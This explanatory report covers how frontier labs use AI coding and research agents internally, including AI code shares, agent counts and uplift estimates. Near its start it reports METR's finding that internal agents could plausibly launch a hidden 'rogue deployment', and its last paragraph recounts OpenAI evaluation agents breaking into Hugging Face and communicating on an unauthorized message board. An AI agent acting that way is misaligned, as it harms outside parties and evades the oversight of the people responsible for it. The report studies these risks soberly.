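# Observed Internal Use of AI Coding and Research Agents at Frontier AI Labs

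## What is being counted, and why it matters

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their staff now use those models to help build the next ones. Engineers delegate programming and debugging to them, and researchers delegate parts of their experiments. Between 2024 and 2026 the companies began to publish figures on this use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detail. As a result, much of what outsiders know is about that one company.

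How many AI workers does a frontier lab run on its own work, and how does that compare with published scenarios of rapid AI progress, in which a lab may run hundreds of thousands or more? A lab can count its employees, but it is unclear how to count an AI system that works for six minutes, starts three others and stops. The figures that companies publish also measure several different things.

### Why the size of the workforce bears on risk

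Arguments that AI progress could run away usually start from the fact that a lab that has trained one model able to do research can run many copies of it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems find software improvements, the improved systems find more, and automated researchers work in parallel around the clock for as long as there is computing power to run them. They expect shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work to slow the loop, and they call the empirical evidence limited. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop the Georgetown University research center held in July 2025, describes some observers who expect full automation and others who regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

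Arguments about AI takeover depend on the same supply of AI workers, located inside the company whose code and computers they would need. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside these companies could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating without people's knowledge, and plausibly had a reason to do so. The number of agents matters because people have to check what they do. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a lab's research needs and the oversight it gets. More automated researchers produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour for people to review, which widens the gap, although AI tools that do some of the reviewing could narrow it.

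Internal use of AI agents can matter even if they don't replace a lab's researchers. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic issued in February and objected, among other things, that the report's argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation.

Observed use shows what labs have so far chosen and managed to do, not the most they could do. A lab might run fewer agents than it could because the chips earn more serving customers, because its staff cannot check any more output, or because the agents are not yet good enough to be worth the cost. A count of agents alone does not distinguish between these cases, which have very different implications for what happens next year.

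### Agents, copies and the computers they run on

An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools. The model receives a goal and writes a command. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next command. This lets an agent open files, change code, run tests, and try again if they fail. A chatbot without tools writes a reply and then waits for a person to respond.

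A copy is one running instance of a model. The trained model is a large file of numbers, and a lab can load it onto many machines, giving each copy its own instructions and its own record of the work so far. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine agents worked in parallel on one safety research problem and shared their findings through a common forum. An agent can also start other agents, usually called subagents, and give them parts of its task. A lab that reports "agents per researcher" therefore has to say whether it includes subagents.

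Inference means running a trained model to produce output, as opposed to training the model. Each copy occupies chips during inference. The lab could use much of the same hardware to serve paying customers or as experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. The lab's compute limits how many copies it can run, and within that limit the number depends on how it budgets that compute.

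Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, sometimes before the model's release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a chart of the company's code output that marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release. Public products can therefore lag behind the models a lab's staff use, and outsiders depend on the lab's disclosures to learn the size of its AI workforce.

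### How lab work changed

Until 2023, people at Anthropic wrote code and documents on laptops, as at any other technology company. Chatbots then took over small parts of the job. An engineer would ask for a short piece of code, copy it into a text editor, run it, and paste the error message back into the chatbot. Each copy of the model needed a person's attention at every step, so the number of useful copies could not far exceed the number of staff.

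Coding agents weakened that link. Anthropic launched its own, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025, which let Claude run code instead of only suggesting it. Over the following year, agents began to edit whole files, then to work for hours and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic (2026) observed the same change among its customers in the June edition of its Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude. Most use had been conversational a year earlier, but by mid-2026 sessions increasingly consisted of long-running tasks.

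OpenAI's staff followed a similar path, perhaps somewhat later. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median member of the research organization made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026 but used them daily by mid-August. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June the heaviest users regularly ran more than 24 hours of agent work in a day, which requires multiple agents working in parallel.

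### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing duplicate web pages from the training data makes a small model better at arithmetic. Without AI, the project takes 40 hours, with 20 spent on writing and debugging code and 20 on planning the comparison, reading the results and discussing them with colleagues. With AI, the coding takes 2 hours of the researcher's time. The researcher starts four agents, each agent starts two subagents, and all twelve run for five hours. The project adds 1,000 lines to the company's shared codebase, and AI wrote 900 of them. Removing the duplicates turns out to make no difference.

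| Quantity | What it measures | In the invented task |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code | The fraction of merged code (code accepted into the shared codebase) that AI wrote | 90% |
| Number of agents | How many copies run at once, or how many hours they run in total | 12 at once, 60 agent-hours |
| Share of work led by AI | How much of the research AI directs, with people in a lesser role | Low: the researcher chose the question, planned the test and judged the result |
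| Uplift | How many times more a person gets done with AI than the same person would without it | About 1.8 (40 hours of work in 22) |
| Acceleration | How many times faster the lab's models improve than in an earlier reference period, whatever the cause | No contribution |

All of these numbers describe the same piece of work, but a reader would conclude that AI had nearly taken over the project or that it had made no difference, depending on whether they read only the top row or only the bottom row.

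In the summer of 2026, a social media post claimed that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) traced the number to a statement about the share of merged code, which doesn't measure how many engineers use agents or how they use them.

Share of code also counts all lines equally. AI may use more lines than a person would for the same function, and people use it for projects they would not have bothered to code by hand. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, gives examples of such projects from METR's office, including a tool that diagrams all the dependencies between tasks in a project. Such code may be useful, but a lab that doubled its code output this way would not have doubled its research.

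Agent counts have a different weakness, which is that the time agents run can differ from the time they save. In the invented task, the agents ran for 60 hours and saved the researcher 18. OpenAI reports agent use in "agent-workdays", each equal to eight hours of agent running time. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautions that this unit measures total running time, not equivalent human productivity. An agent may spend an hour on a task a person would finish in ten minutes, or the reverse. Running time may still be the more useful figure for questions of oversight, since a person or system has to monitor the agents whether or not their work is good.

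The share of work that AI leads is the hardest of the five to define, because it depends on how one divides up research. Chan and colleagues divide it into choosing ideas, designing experiments (which for them includes writing the code), running them and analyzing the results. OpenAI sorts its agents' output into six phases defined by the research group Epoch AI, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. A lab could automate every phase between those two and still have people leading the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track the extent to which AI performs AI research, the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute.

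Measuring uplift means comparing someone's work with AI to how the same person would have done the same work without it. Researchers can't observe the second case, so they have to ask people to estimate it or run a trial that allows AI on some tasks and forbids it on others.

### Amdahl's law

In the invented task, coding became ten times faster and the project as a whole became less than twice as fast. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the general argument in 1967, about programs that run on several processors. Let *p* be the share of the original time that goes to the part being improved, and let *s* be the number of times faster that part becomes. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − *p* and the improved part now takes *p*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new gives

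speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If coding is half the job and AI makes it ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even instantaneous coding would only raise the speedup to 2, because the other half of the job would remain. Further gains in coding speed therefore add little. After the tenfold improvement, coding takes 2 of the researcher's 22 hours, so doubling its speed again saves one hour. Widening the range of tasks that AI can do helps far more. If AI made 90% of the job ten times faster, the whole job would go about 5.3 times faster.

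Anthropic ran into this limit as its staff pushed more code, and found that human code review had become a new bottleneck. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

The law assumes that the mix of work stays fixed, so that every project needs as much non-coding work as before. That is probably too strict. A researcher for whom code has become cheap may test ten variants instead of reasoning out which one is best, and so replace some thinking with coding. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can stand in for another. Kwa uses it in a formula for uplift,

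*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

where β is the share of time that coding took before AI and *g* is the speedup on coding. The formula assumes that researchers divide their time in the best possible way and that AI helps with nothing except code. At σ = 0 it reduces to Amdahl's law. For coding that was half the job and is now ten times faster, it gives:

| σ | How the two kinds of work relate | Uplift |
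|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed proportions (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | Hard to substitute | 2.3 |
| 1 | Intermediate case, where the formula becomes *g*^β | 3.2 |
| 2 | Easy to substitute | 5.5 |

So the same coding speedup fits an uplift anywhere from under 2 to more than 5, depending on σ, and the right value of σ is uncertain. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a study of successive generations of AI coding tools, estimates σ at 0.25 between AI-generated code and human review, which is close to a strict bottleneck. Kwa infers from Anthropic's code output that σ there is at least 0.5 between coding and everything else a researcher does. Both could be right, because review is the task most tightly bound to code, and coding may substitute more easily for other parts of research. Kwa's inference also assumes that new lines of code are worth as much as old ones, and some colleagues at METR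 disagree with the modeling. Jones's economic model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* uses the same factors: the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

Amdahl's law has also come up in disputes about AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In a forum exchange titled *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one commenter grants that an AI with superb judgment about which experiments to run could make up for some slowness elsewhere, but holds that the slowest step can still limit a complex process. The commenter adds that the scenario's milestones can be read as already allowing for this. Its "superhuman coder" has to beat all human research engineers at every pure engineering task, including the one where AI is weakest.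 A system that excelled at most coding tasks but did poorly at some would not meet that milestone, however much code it wrote.

Acceleration depends on more than uplift, because research at a frontier lab needs compute as well as people. Kwa cites a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research grows with labor to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. Under this rule, an uplift of 1.8 for every researcher would make the lab's research about 1.4 times faster, while tripling the compute without any help from AI would make it about 1.6 times faster. The exponents are a guess, but it is difficult in practice to separate the effect of AI from that of compute. OpenAI's researchers each run more experiments than before, but the company's compute also grew significantly over the same period.

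A measurement of acceleration therefore doesn't show how much of it AI caused. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether the company's internal capabilities were growing faster than before, and METR's researchers also gave a view on how much of the change came from AI (as reported in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). The other evidence on the five quantities consists of company counts of merged code and running agents, ratings of how much research AI leads, staff surveys, and controlled trials.

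## Company figures for code written by AI

By spring 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each put the share of their code written by AI at 75% or higher. These figures are hard to compare because the companies count different things and often don't explain how they count.

| Company | Date | Share | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | Over 25% | New code |
| Google | April 2025 | About 30% | New code |
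| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code "AI-generated and approved by engineers" |
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged lines |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic | By mid-2026 | 90% or more | Leaders' estimates, which include scripts and experimental code |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions" to the codebase |
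| OpenAI | Spring 2026 | About 80% | The company's code, either written or assisted by AI |

Google's figures come from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who gave the first on an earnings call that Fortune (2024) covered. Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) adds the figure for April 2025, and Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives those for autumn 2025 and April 2026. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still quoted the April 2026 figure in late October 2026, so Google has probably not updated it since.

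The Anthropic figures up to mid-2026 appear in the company's post *When AI builds itself*. The September figure comes from its S-1/A, an amended document filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an AI-generated brief on a Chinese financial news site, reports the September figure without explaining what counts as a contribution.

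OpenAI's figure of 80% comes from a conference remark by its president, Greg Brockman. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) says this could mean either that AI wrote 80% of the lines in the codebase or that AI was involved somehow in 80% of the coding work. Brockman added that it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing, which fits the second meaning better. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likewise describes an earlier claim by Brockman as covering code that OpenAI's models had authored or co-authored.

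Two other OpenAI statements are easy to mistake for measures of how much code AI writes. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "Codex users" wrote almost all new code at the company, according to techyes' *Sam altman almost all new code written at openai today is written by codex users*. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and its users may still type much of their code by hand. OpenAI has also reported that Codex produces 99.8% of the company's internal output tokens, the units of text that models generate. This is Codex's share of the output from OpenAI's internal AI tools, and it excludes anything people write themselves.

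Meta set a target instead of reporting a share. It wanted 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit in 2026. If all engineers produced equal amounts of code, Meta could reach that target with AI involved in only about half of it. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, forecast that AI would generate 95% of all code within five years. His forecast covers the whole industry and is little evidence of how much of Microsoft's own code AI writes today.

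### What goes into the fraction

Google's engineers have published the clearest account of how a company calculates the share of its code written by AI. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, June 2024) reported that AI completed 50% of code characters. This figure is the number of characters in AI suggestions that engineers accepted, divided by the total of those characters and the ones engineers typed. It excludes text that engineers copied and pasted.

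A later paper from the company, *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the share depends on whether the denominator includes pasted text. Over four weeks in March 2025, AI wrote 70.6% of the code when pasted text was excluded and 28.7% when it was included. These figures imply that out of every 100 characters, about 29 came from AI, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting.

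The 28.7% is close to the 30% that Pichai gave a month later, which suggests that Pichai's early figures included pasted text. That would also explain why Google's engineers reported 50% in June 2024 while Pichai reported only a quarter that October. But the match could be a coincidence.

This kind of measure can also change for reasons that have little to do with the AI's capability. When Google's engineers found a better way to reuse earlier model suggestions, so that more of them appeared in time, the AI share rose by 41% in relative terms. The measure counts characters when an engineer accepts them, so a suggestion that the engineer deletes ten minutes later still adds to the total. Code that someone pastes in from a chatbot counts as pasted text. It is unclear how a measure based on typing and accepting suggestions would count edits that an agent makes by itself, so Google may have changed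 its method by the time it reported 75%.

Anthropic counts lines later, when they are merged into the production codebase. It can trace more than 80% of merged lines to Claude, and it gives two reasons why this figure is conservative. The tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and the remaining lines include code that ordinary software generated automatically, which no person wrote by hand.

The higher estimates from the company's leaders include scripts and experimental code. Researchers write a lot of code that never enters a shared codebase, such as a script used once to plot a result. AI writes a larger share of this code because mistakes in it do little harm and nobody else has to maintain it.

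Suppose a small team merges 2,000 lines of code in a week. An agent wrote 1,000 of them, people typed 600, and ordinary software generated the other 400. The agent also wrote 8,000 lines of scripts and experiments that the team ran once and never merged. The team merged the 2,000 lines in 20 changes, and people consulted AI on 19 of them.

| What the team counts | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
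| All merged lines | 1,000 / 2,000 | 50% |
| Merged lines, without automatically generated code | 1,000 / 1,600 | 63% |
| All code, merged or not | 9,000 / 10,000 | 90% |
| Merged changes in which AI played some part | 19 / 20 | 95% |

The team could truthfully report any of these figures. The last row is the loosest measure because it counts a change that an agent wrote entirely the same as one where an engineer asked AI a single question.

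Google's 75% figure covers code that AI generated and engineers approved. An engineer may rewrite half of a draft before approving it or may barely look at it, so approval doesn't show how much of the final code AI wrote.

### The forecast of 90%

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He said programmers would still specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions. He didn't make clear whether he was talking about Anthropic or about programmers everywhere.

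Six months later Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Several news articles nevertheless reported that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code.

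Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed this the same month. Redwood, an AI safety research organization, took the forecast to be about Anthropic, which it considered the charitable reading. It estimated that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and about 50% across the company. The share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if every useful script was also counted. Redwood based these estimates on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff, so they are informed guesses.

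Redwood's definition included code that employees would never have bothered to write by hand, provided it was the sort of thing employees do. It excluded code that models write during training and synthetic data (material that AI generates for training other models). Without that exclusion, the question would be trivial at any AI lab, since models in training can write far more code than the staff.

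Redwood expected the forecast to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic put AI's share of merged lines at more than 80% for May 2026, 14 months after the forecast. Because the tracing had gaps, the true share may already have been close to 90%. By September 2026, after 18 months, the company reported more than 90%. The forecast therefore came true up to a year late if it was about merged code at Anthropic, and roughly on time if it included throwaway scripts.

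It was much further off as a forecast about all programmers. GitHub hosts much of the world's software and publishes figures on pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into a codebase. Agents opened just over 40% of them in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026), *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. This percentage doesn't translate directly into a share of code written by AI, because people also use AI in the pull requests they open themselves. According to EconoTimes, the software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

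Statements by individual engineers are weaker evidence than any of these figures. Anthropic quotes one employee who had not personally written any code for about five months. AI's share of that person's code is 100%, but Anthropic chose the quotation from internal discussions, and it does not show how common the experience is. Another employee claimed at a conference in 2025 that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, a claim Redwood judges to be false.

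### Who gains from a high figure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell coding tools, so reporting that AI writes a high percentage of their own code is good advertising. Redwood noted that Amodei had an incentive to suggest both that the forecast was right and that AI was progressing quickly. OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public when Brockman gave the 80% figure, and The Next Web observed that such claims help justify the company's spending on computing power.

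A company can also raise the share by asking its staff to use more AI. Google ties the use of AI tools to performance reviews in some cases, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. The Next Web noted that no independent party had verified OpenAI's data on its own staff, and that OpenAI had not said whether it encourages employees to use Codex. Even without being told to, engineers at these companies have good reason to use the tools heavily, because it helps them find faults in the product.

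The numbers may still be accurate. Redwood objected mainly to offhand remarks and said it would trust a specific figure in a formal document. Anthropic has since provided something close to that, first in a post that explains the count and then in a securities filing, where false statements can have legal consequences. OpenAI's number still comes from its president's remarks.

### Eight times as much merged code

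Even if the 90% figure were accurate, it would not measure how much more engineers get done. Redwood guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. One reader replied that this could only be true if the quality of merged code had fallen a lot, and would have been surprised by a gain of less than four times.

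Anthropic has also published figures for the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day. This number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude started to run code, and rose faster in 2026 as models began to work for longer on their own. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity and not quality. It also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write.

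"Typical" is imprecise here, and Kwa reads the figure as a mean, which a few very prolific people can raise. The figure divides all merged code by the number of active contributors, defined as those who contributed code in the previous twelve months. If people who rarely contributed stopped, the average would rise without anyone writing more, though Kwa considers this unlikely to explain much. Anthropic's post also gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another, but the choice probably makes little difference because the line is flat up to 2024.

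According to 金融界, Anthropic's filing reports that code per engineer per day in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The multiple had been 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 in the second. The jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter is far larger than the earlier increases. Engineers may have begun to let agents merge large amounts of code with little supervision, or Anthropic may have counted something different in the filing.

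The code share and the growth in output can be checked against each other. If Claude wrote just over 80% of merged lines in spring 2026 and engineers merged eight times as much as in 2024, then the lines not attributed to Claude were up to 1.6 times the 2024 output per engineer. Engineers who hand most of their coding to Claude are unlikely to type more code than before. Much of the remainder is probably Claude's work that the tracing missed, or automatically generated code, as Anthropic suggests. If engineers typed no more code than in 2024, Claude's real share would have to be at least 87.5%.

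The other labs have published less about output per engineer. Tabachnyk and colleagues compared about 36,000 Google developers who adopted one AI editing tool during 2024 with 18,000 who did not. They estimate that adopters submitted 17.5% more changes per month than they would have without the tool. The tool came before agents were in wide use, and developers chose whether to adopt it.

Epoch AI, an outside group, examined the public repository of OpenAI's Codex, where anyone can see each merged change. It asked three AI models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, used the middle estimate, and added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these contributor-days contained work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, compared with 2% a year earlier. The rise was uneven,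 with the share at or below 1% in the second half of 2025. The 2% figure represents only two of the 101 contributor-days in the earliest quarter.

Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The three models' estimates also differed in scale, and for the median change the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. Even so, large daily outputs appear to have become more common at OpenAI in early 2026, around the time the slope steepened at Anthropic.

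### Kwa's estimate of uplift

Kwa tried to work out what an eightfold rise in code implies for uplift. Code output equals coding speed multiplied by the time spent coding. If AI had made coding 100 times faster and researchers had kept coding for half of their day, output would have risen a hundredfold. It rose only eightfold, so either the speedup was smaller or researchers moved their time to other work. How they divide their time shows how much they value additional code.

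In the simplest version, researchers spend a share β of their time on coding both before and after AI arrives, and AI helps with nothing else. If *M* is the multiple by which code output rises, uplift is

*U* = *M*^β

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa asked people what value of β they found reasonable and chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median answer.

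The more general version lets researchers shift their time, and uses the elasticity of substitution σ (how easily coding can stand in for other work). The speedup on coding, *g*, is unknown, but it has to satisfy

*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1)

For an eightfold rise, the uplift is nearly 3 and hardly depends on σ. If coding is a poor substitute for other work, the speedup must have been very large, and researchers have spent the time it freed on everything else. If coding is a good substitute, the speedup was modest and researchers now code nearly all day.

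| σ | Coding speedup implied by an 8-fold rise | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift for an 8-fold rise | Uplift for a 45-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 12.2 |

The stability is partly luck. Kwa shows that the effect of σ cancels out almost exactly when *M* is near *e*², or about 7.4, and 8 is close to that. The last column applies the same formulas to the 45-fold rise from Anthropic's filing, and its estimates range from under 4 to more than 12. At σ = 0.5 the model would also require coding to have become about 550 times faster. The method therefore gives little information about the third quarter, even if the new figure is comparable with the old one.

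The result is also sensitive to β, the share of a researcher's time that coding used to take. In the simple version, an eightfold rise gives an uplift of about 1.9 if β is 30% and 4.3 if it is 70%. Kwa acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary β.

AI probably speeds up some kinds of coding more than others. In the third version, Kwa separates low-stakes code, such as a quick plot, from high-stakes code, such as the core of a large training run, and assumes that AI helps much less with high-stakes code. If each took half of coding time before AI, an eightfold rise would mean that low-stakes code became about 23 times faster to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster. Uplift would then be 2.5, and it would range from 2.3 to 2.7 across the splits that Kwa finds plausible.

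Kwa concludes that uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Uplift is higher if AI also helps with reading, planning and writing. In the simple version, making that work 1.3 times faster raises uplift from 2.8 to 3.2.

Most of the objections concern the value of the new lines. One is that AI code is wordy. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten open-source developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. If that estimate held at Anthropic, the real rise in code would be 4.4-fold, and Kwa's third version would give an uplift of only 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa replies that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, so wordiness can't explain most of the rise after that. Commenters on the post thought the factor might be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.5. One proposed testing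 this by having AI delete every line it can from samples of human and AI code without changing what the code does, then comparing how much is left.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, adjusted for both wordiness and low-value code. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 2.5-fold, and the simple formula gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from a single number.

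Another commenter argued that much of the new code goes into products such as Claude Code. Writing it may be a sensible way to win customers, but it doesn't directly advance research. The same person doubted the assumption in Kwa's model that Anthropic's staff divide their time optimally. Lines of code are easy to see and praise, and people tend to produce more of what others notice, even without a formal reward. A commenter who builds software with agents reported that a shortage of good product ideas had become the main limit. The commenter's team could test more ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

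Wordy code, barely useful code or badly divided time could each alone bring the estimate below 2, but Kwa considers this unlikely because the effect would have to be very large. Anthropic could collect the most useful missing facts, which are how its researchers now divide their time and how much of the new code goes into research.

### Quality of the code

Anthropic's evidence on quality comes partly from its records of Claude Code sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and counted one as a success only if the user had not needed to correct the agent. Users don't correct mistakes they fail to notice, so the true rate could be lower.

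Working code also has to be clear enough for another engineer to build on. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagree. The company expects it to be better than human code within a year. These staff use Claude daily and know the codebase well, but they work for the company that sells it.

Some results are easier to check in principle. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on past changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This test is evidence that AI can find bugs in code, much of it written by people,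 but it doesn't measure how many bugs AI-written code contains.

Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports that 59% of respondents to the company's 2025 survey of software developers said AI had improved the quality of their code. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Next Web, is more skeptical and argues that code can pass every test and still be insecure or hard to maintain. Such problems may take months to show up.

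Records from other companies give some support to this concern. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding became more productive with agents, but reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Total software output rose less than coding productivity did. Few of these firms are likely to resemble a frontier lab, where engineers get the newest models first and have more practice with them. Anthropic has not published equivalent numbers for its own code, such as how often reviewers send back Claude's changes or how many of Claude's merged lines engineers later have to replace.

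## How many agents run inside the labs, and on what computing power

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were active at the same time on the platform that Anthropic's staff use most. Anthropic published the figure in September in the post introducing its R&D Automation Index, a rating of how much research work AI does. No other frontier lab appears to have published a similar count. 박정환 (2026) noted in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary of the post for a Korean developers' forum, that the figure covers a single platform. Agents on Anthropic's other internal platforms would add to the total. The count excludes the copies of Claude that serve paying customers, and presumably those that run inside training.

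Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*), so 30,000 agents is eight or nine per employee. Each active agent may not be doing a person's work, because it may be waiting for a test to finish or for a person to answer a question, or it may be a subagent with a small part of a larger task. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes agents that delegate dozens of tasks to subagents. If every agent that a person started had 29 subagents, 30,000 agents would be working on only 1,000 assignments.

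Many of the agents probably have nothing to do with AI research. Even nontechnical staff at Anthropic have personal agents that watch their email and calendars, compile to-do lists and brief them before meetings. If these run on the same platform, each one adds as much to the total as an agent debugging a training run.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic’s Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code*, reported in June that Cherny, the head of Claude Code, manages tens of thousands of agents at once on some days. On those days, he could be running as many agents as the entire August count. Nobody can read the output of that many agents, so most of them must send it to other agents or to ordinary software.

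### Working hours and waiting hours

A month after the count, Anthropic published a study of its own workforce that measured agents' activity in hours. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents were running six hours for every hour that employees worked. Agents' hours first exceeded employees' hours in March. According to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), the researchers used personnel records, agent logs, calendars and Slack threads, and interviewed 17 employees. They also found that agents spend 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person.

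These figures allow a rough check on the count of 30,000. If 3,500 employees each work 40 hours a week, they work 140,000 hours in total, and their agents run for 840,000 hours. Over the 168 hours in a week, that is an average of 5,000 agents at any time. This average includes waiting agents only if the study's agent-hours include waiting time.

| Agent-hours | Open sessions, on average | Agents working, on average |
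|---|---|---|
| Include time spent waiting for people | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Exclude time spent waiting for people | 25,000 | 5,000 |

The 25,000 is fairly close to Anthropic's count of 30,000 "active" agents, so those may have been mostly open sessions, with only a minority doing anything at a given moment. But the match could be a coincidence, because the study's ratio covers only interactive sessions, while the platform may also run background agents that don't wait for a person. People also open most of their sessions during the working day, so the number on a weekday afternoon is well above the average. In both rows of the table, the average number of interactive agents actually working is between 0.3 and 1.4 per employee, far below eight or nine.

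### What other labs have published

OpenAI reports how long its agents run but not how many there are. By June 2026, its heaviest users regularly reached daily totals of more than 24 hours each, equivalent to just over one agent running around the clock. Anthropic's average of eight or nine agents per employee looks far higher, even though it includes people who make little use of agents, but the two figures are not comparable if only Anthropic's includes waiting agents.

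Codex accounts for 99.8% of OpenAI's internal output tokens, which suggests that coding agents have displaced chatbots inside the company, but the number of agents can't be worked out from that percentage.

One count of OpenAI agents comes from an accident in July 2026, when agents in one of the company's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. OpenAI can evidently run at least that many agents for a single evaluation. But these agents were being tested, so their number gives little idea of how many agents OpenAI's researchers use for their own work.

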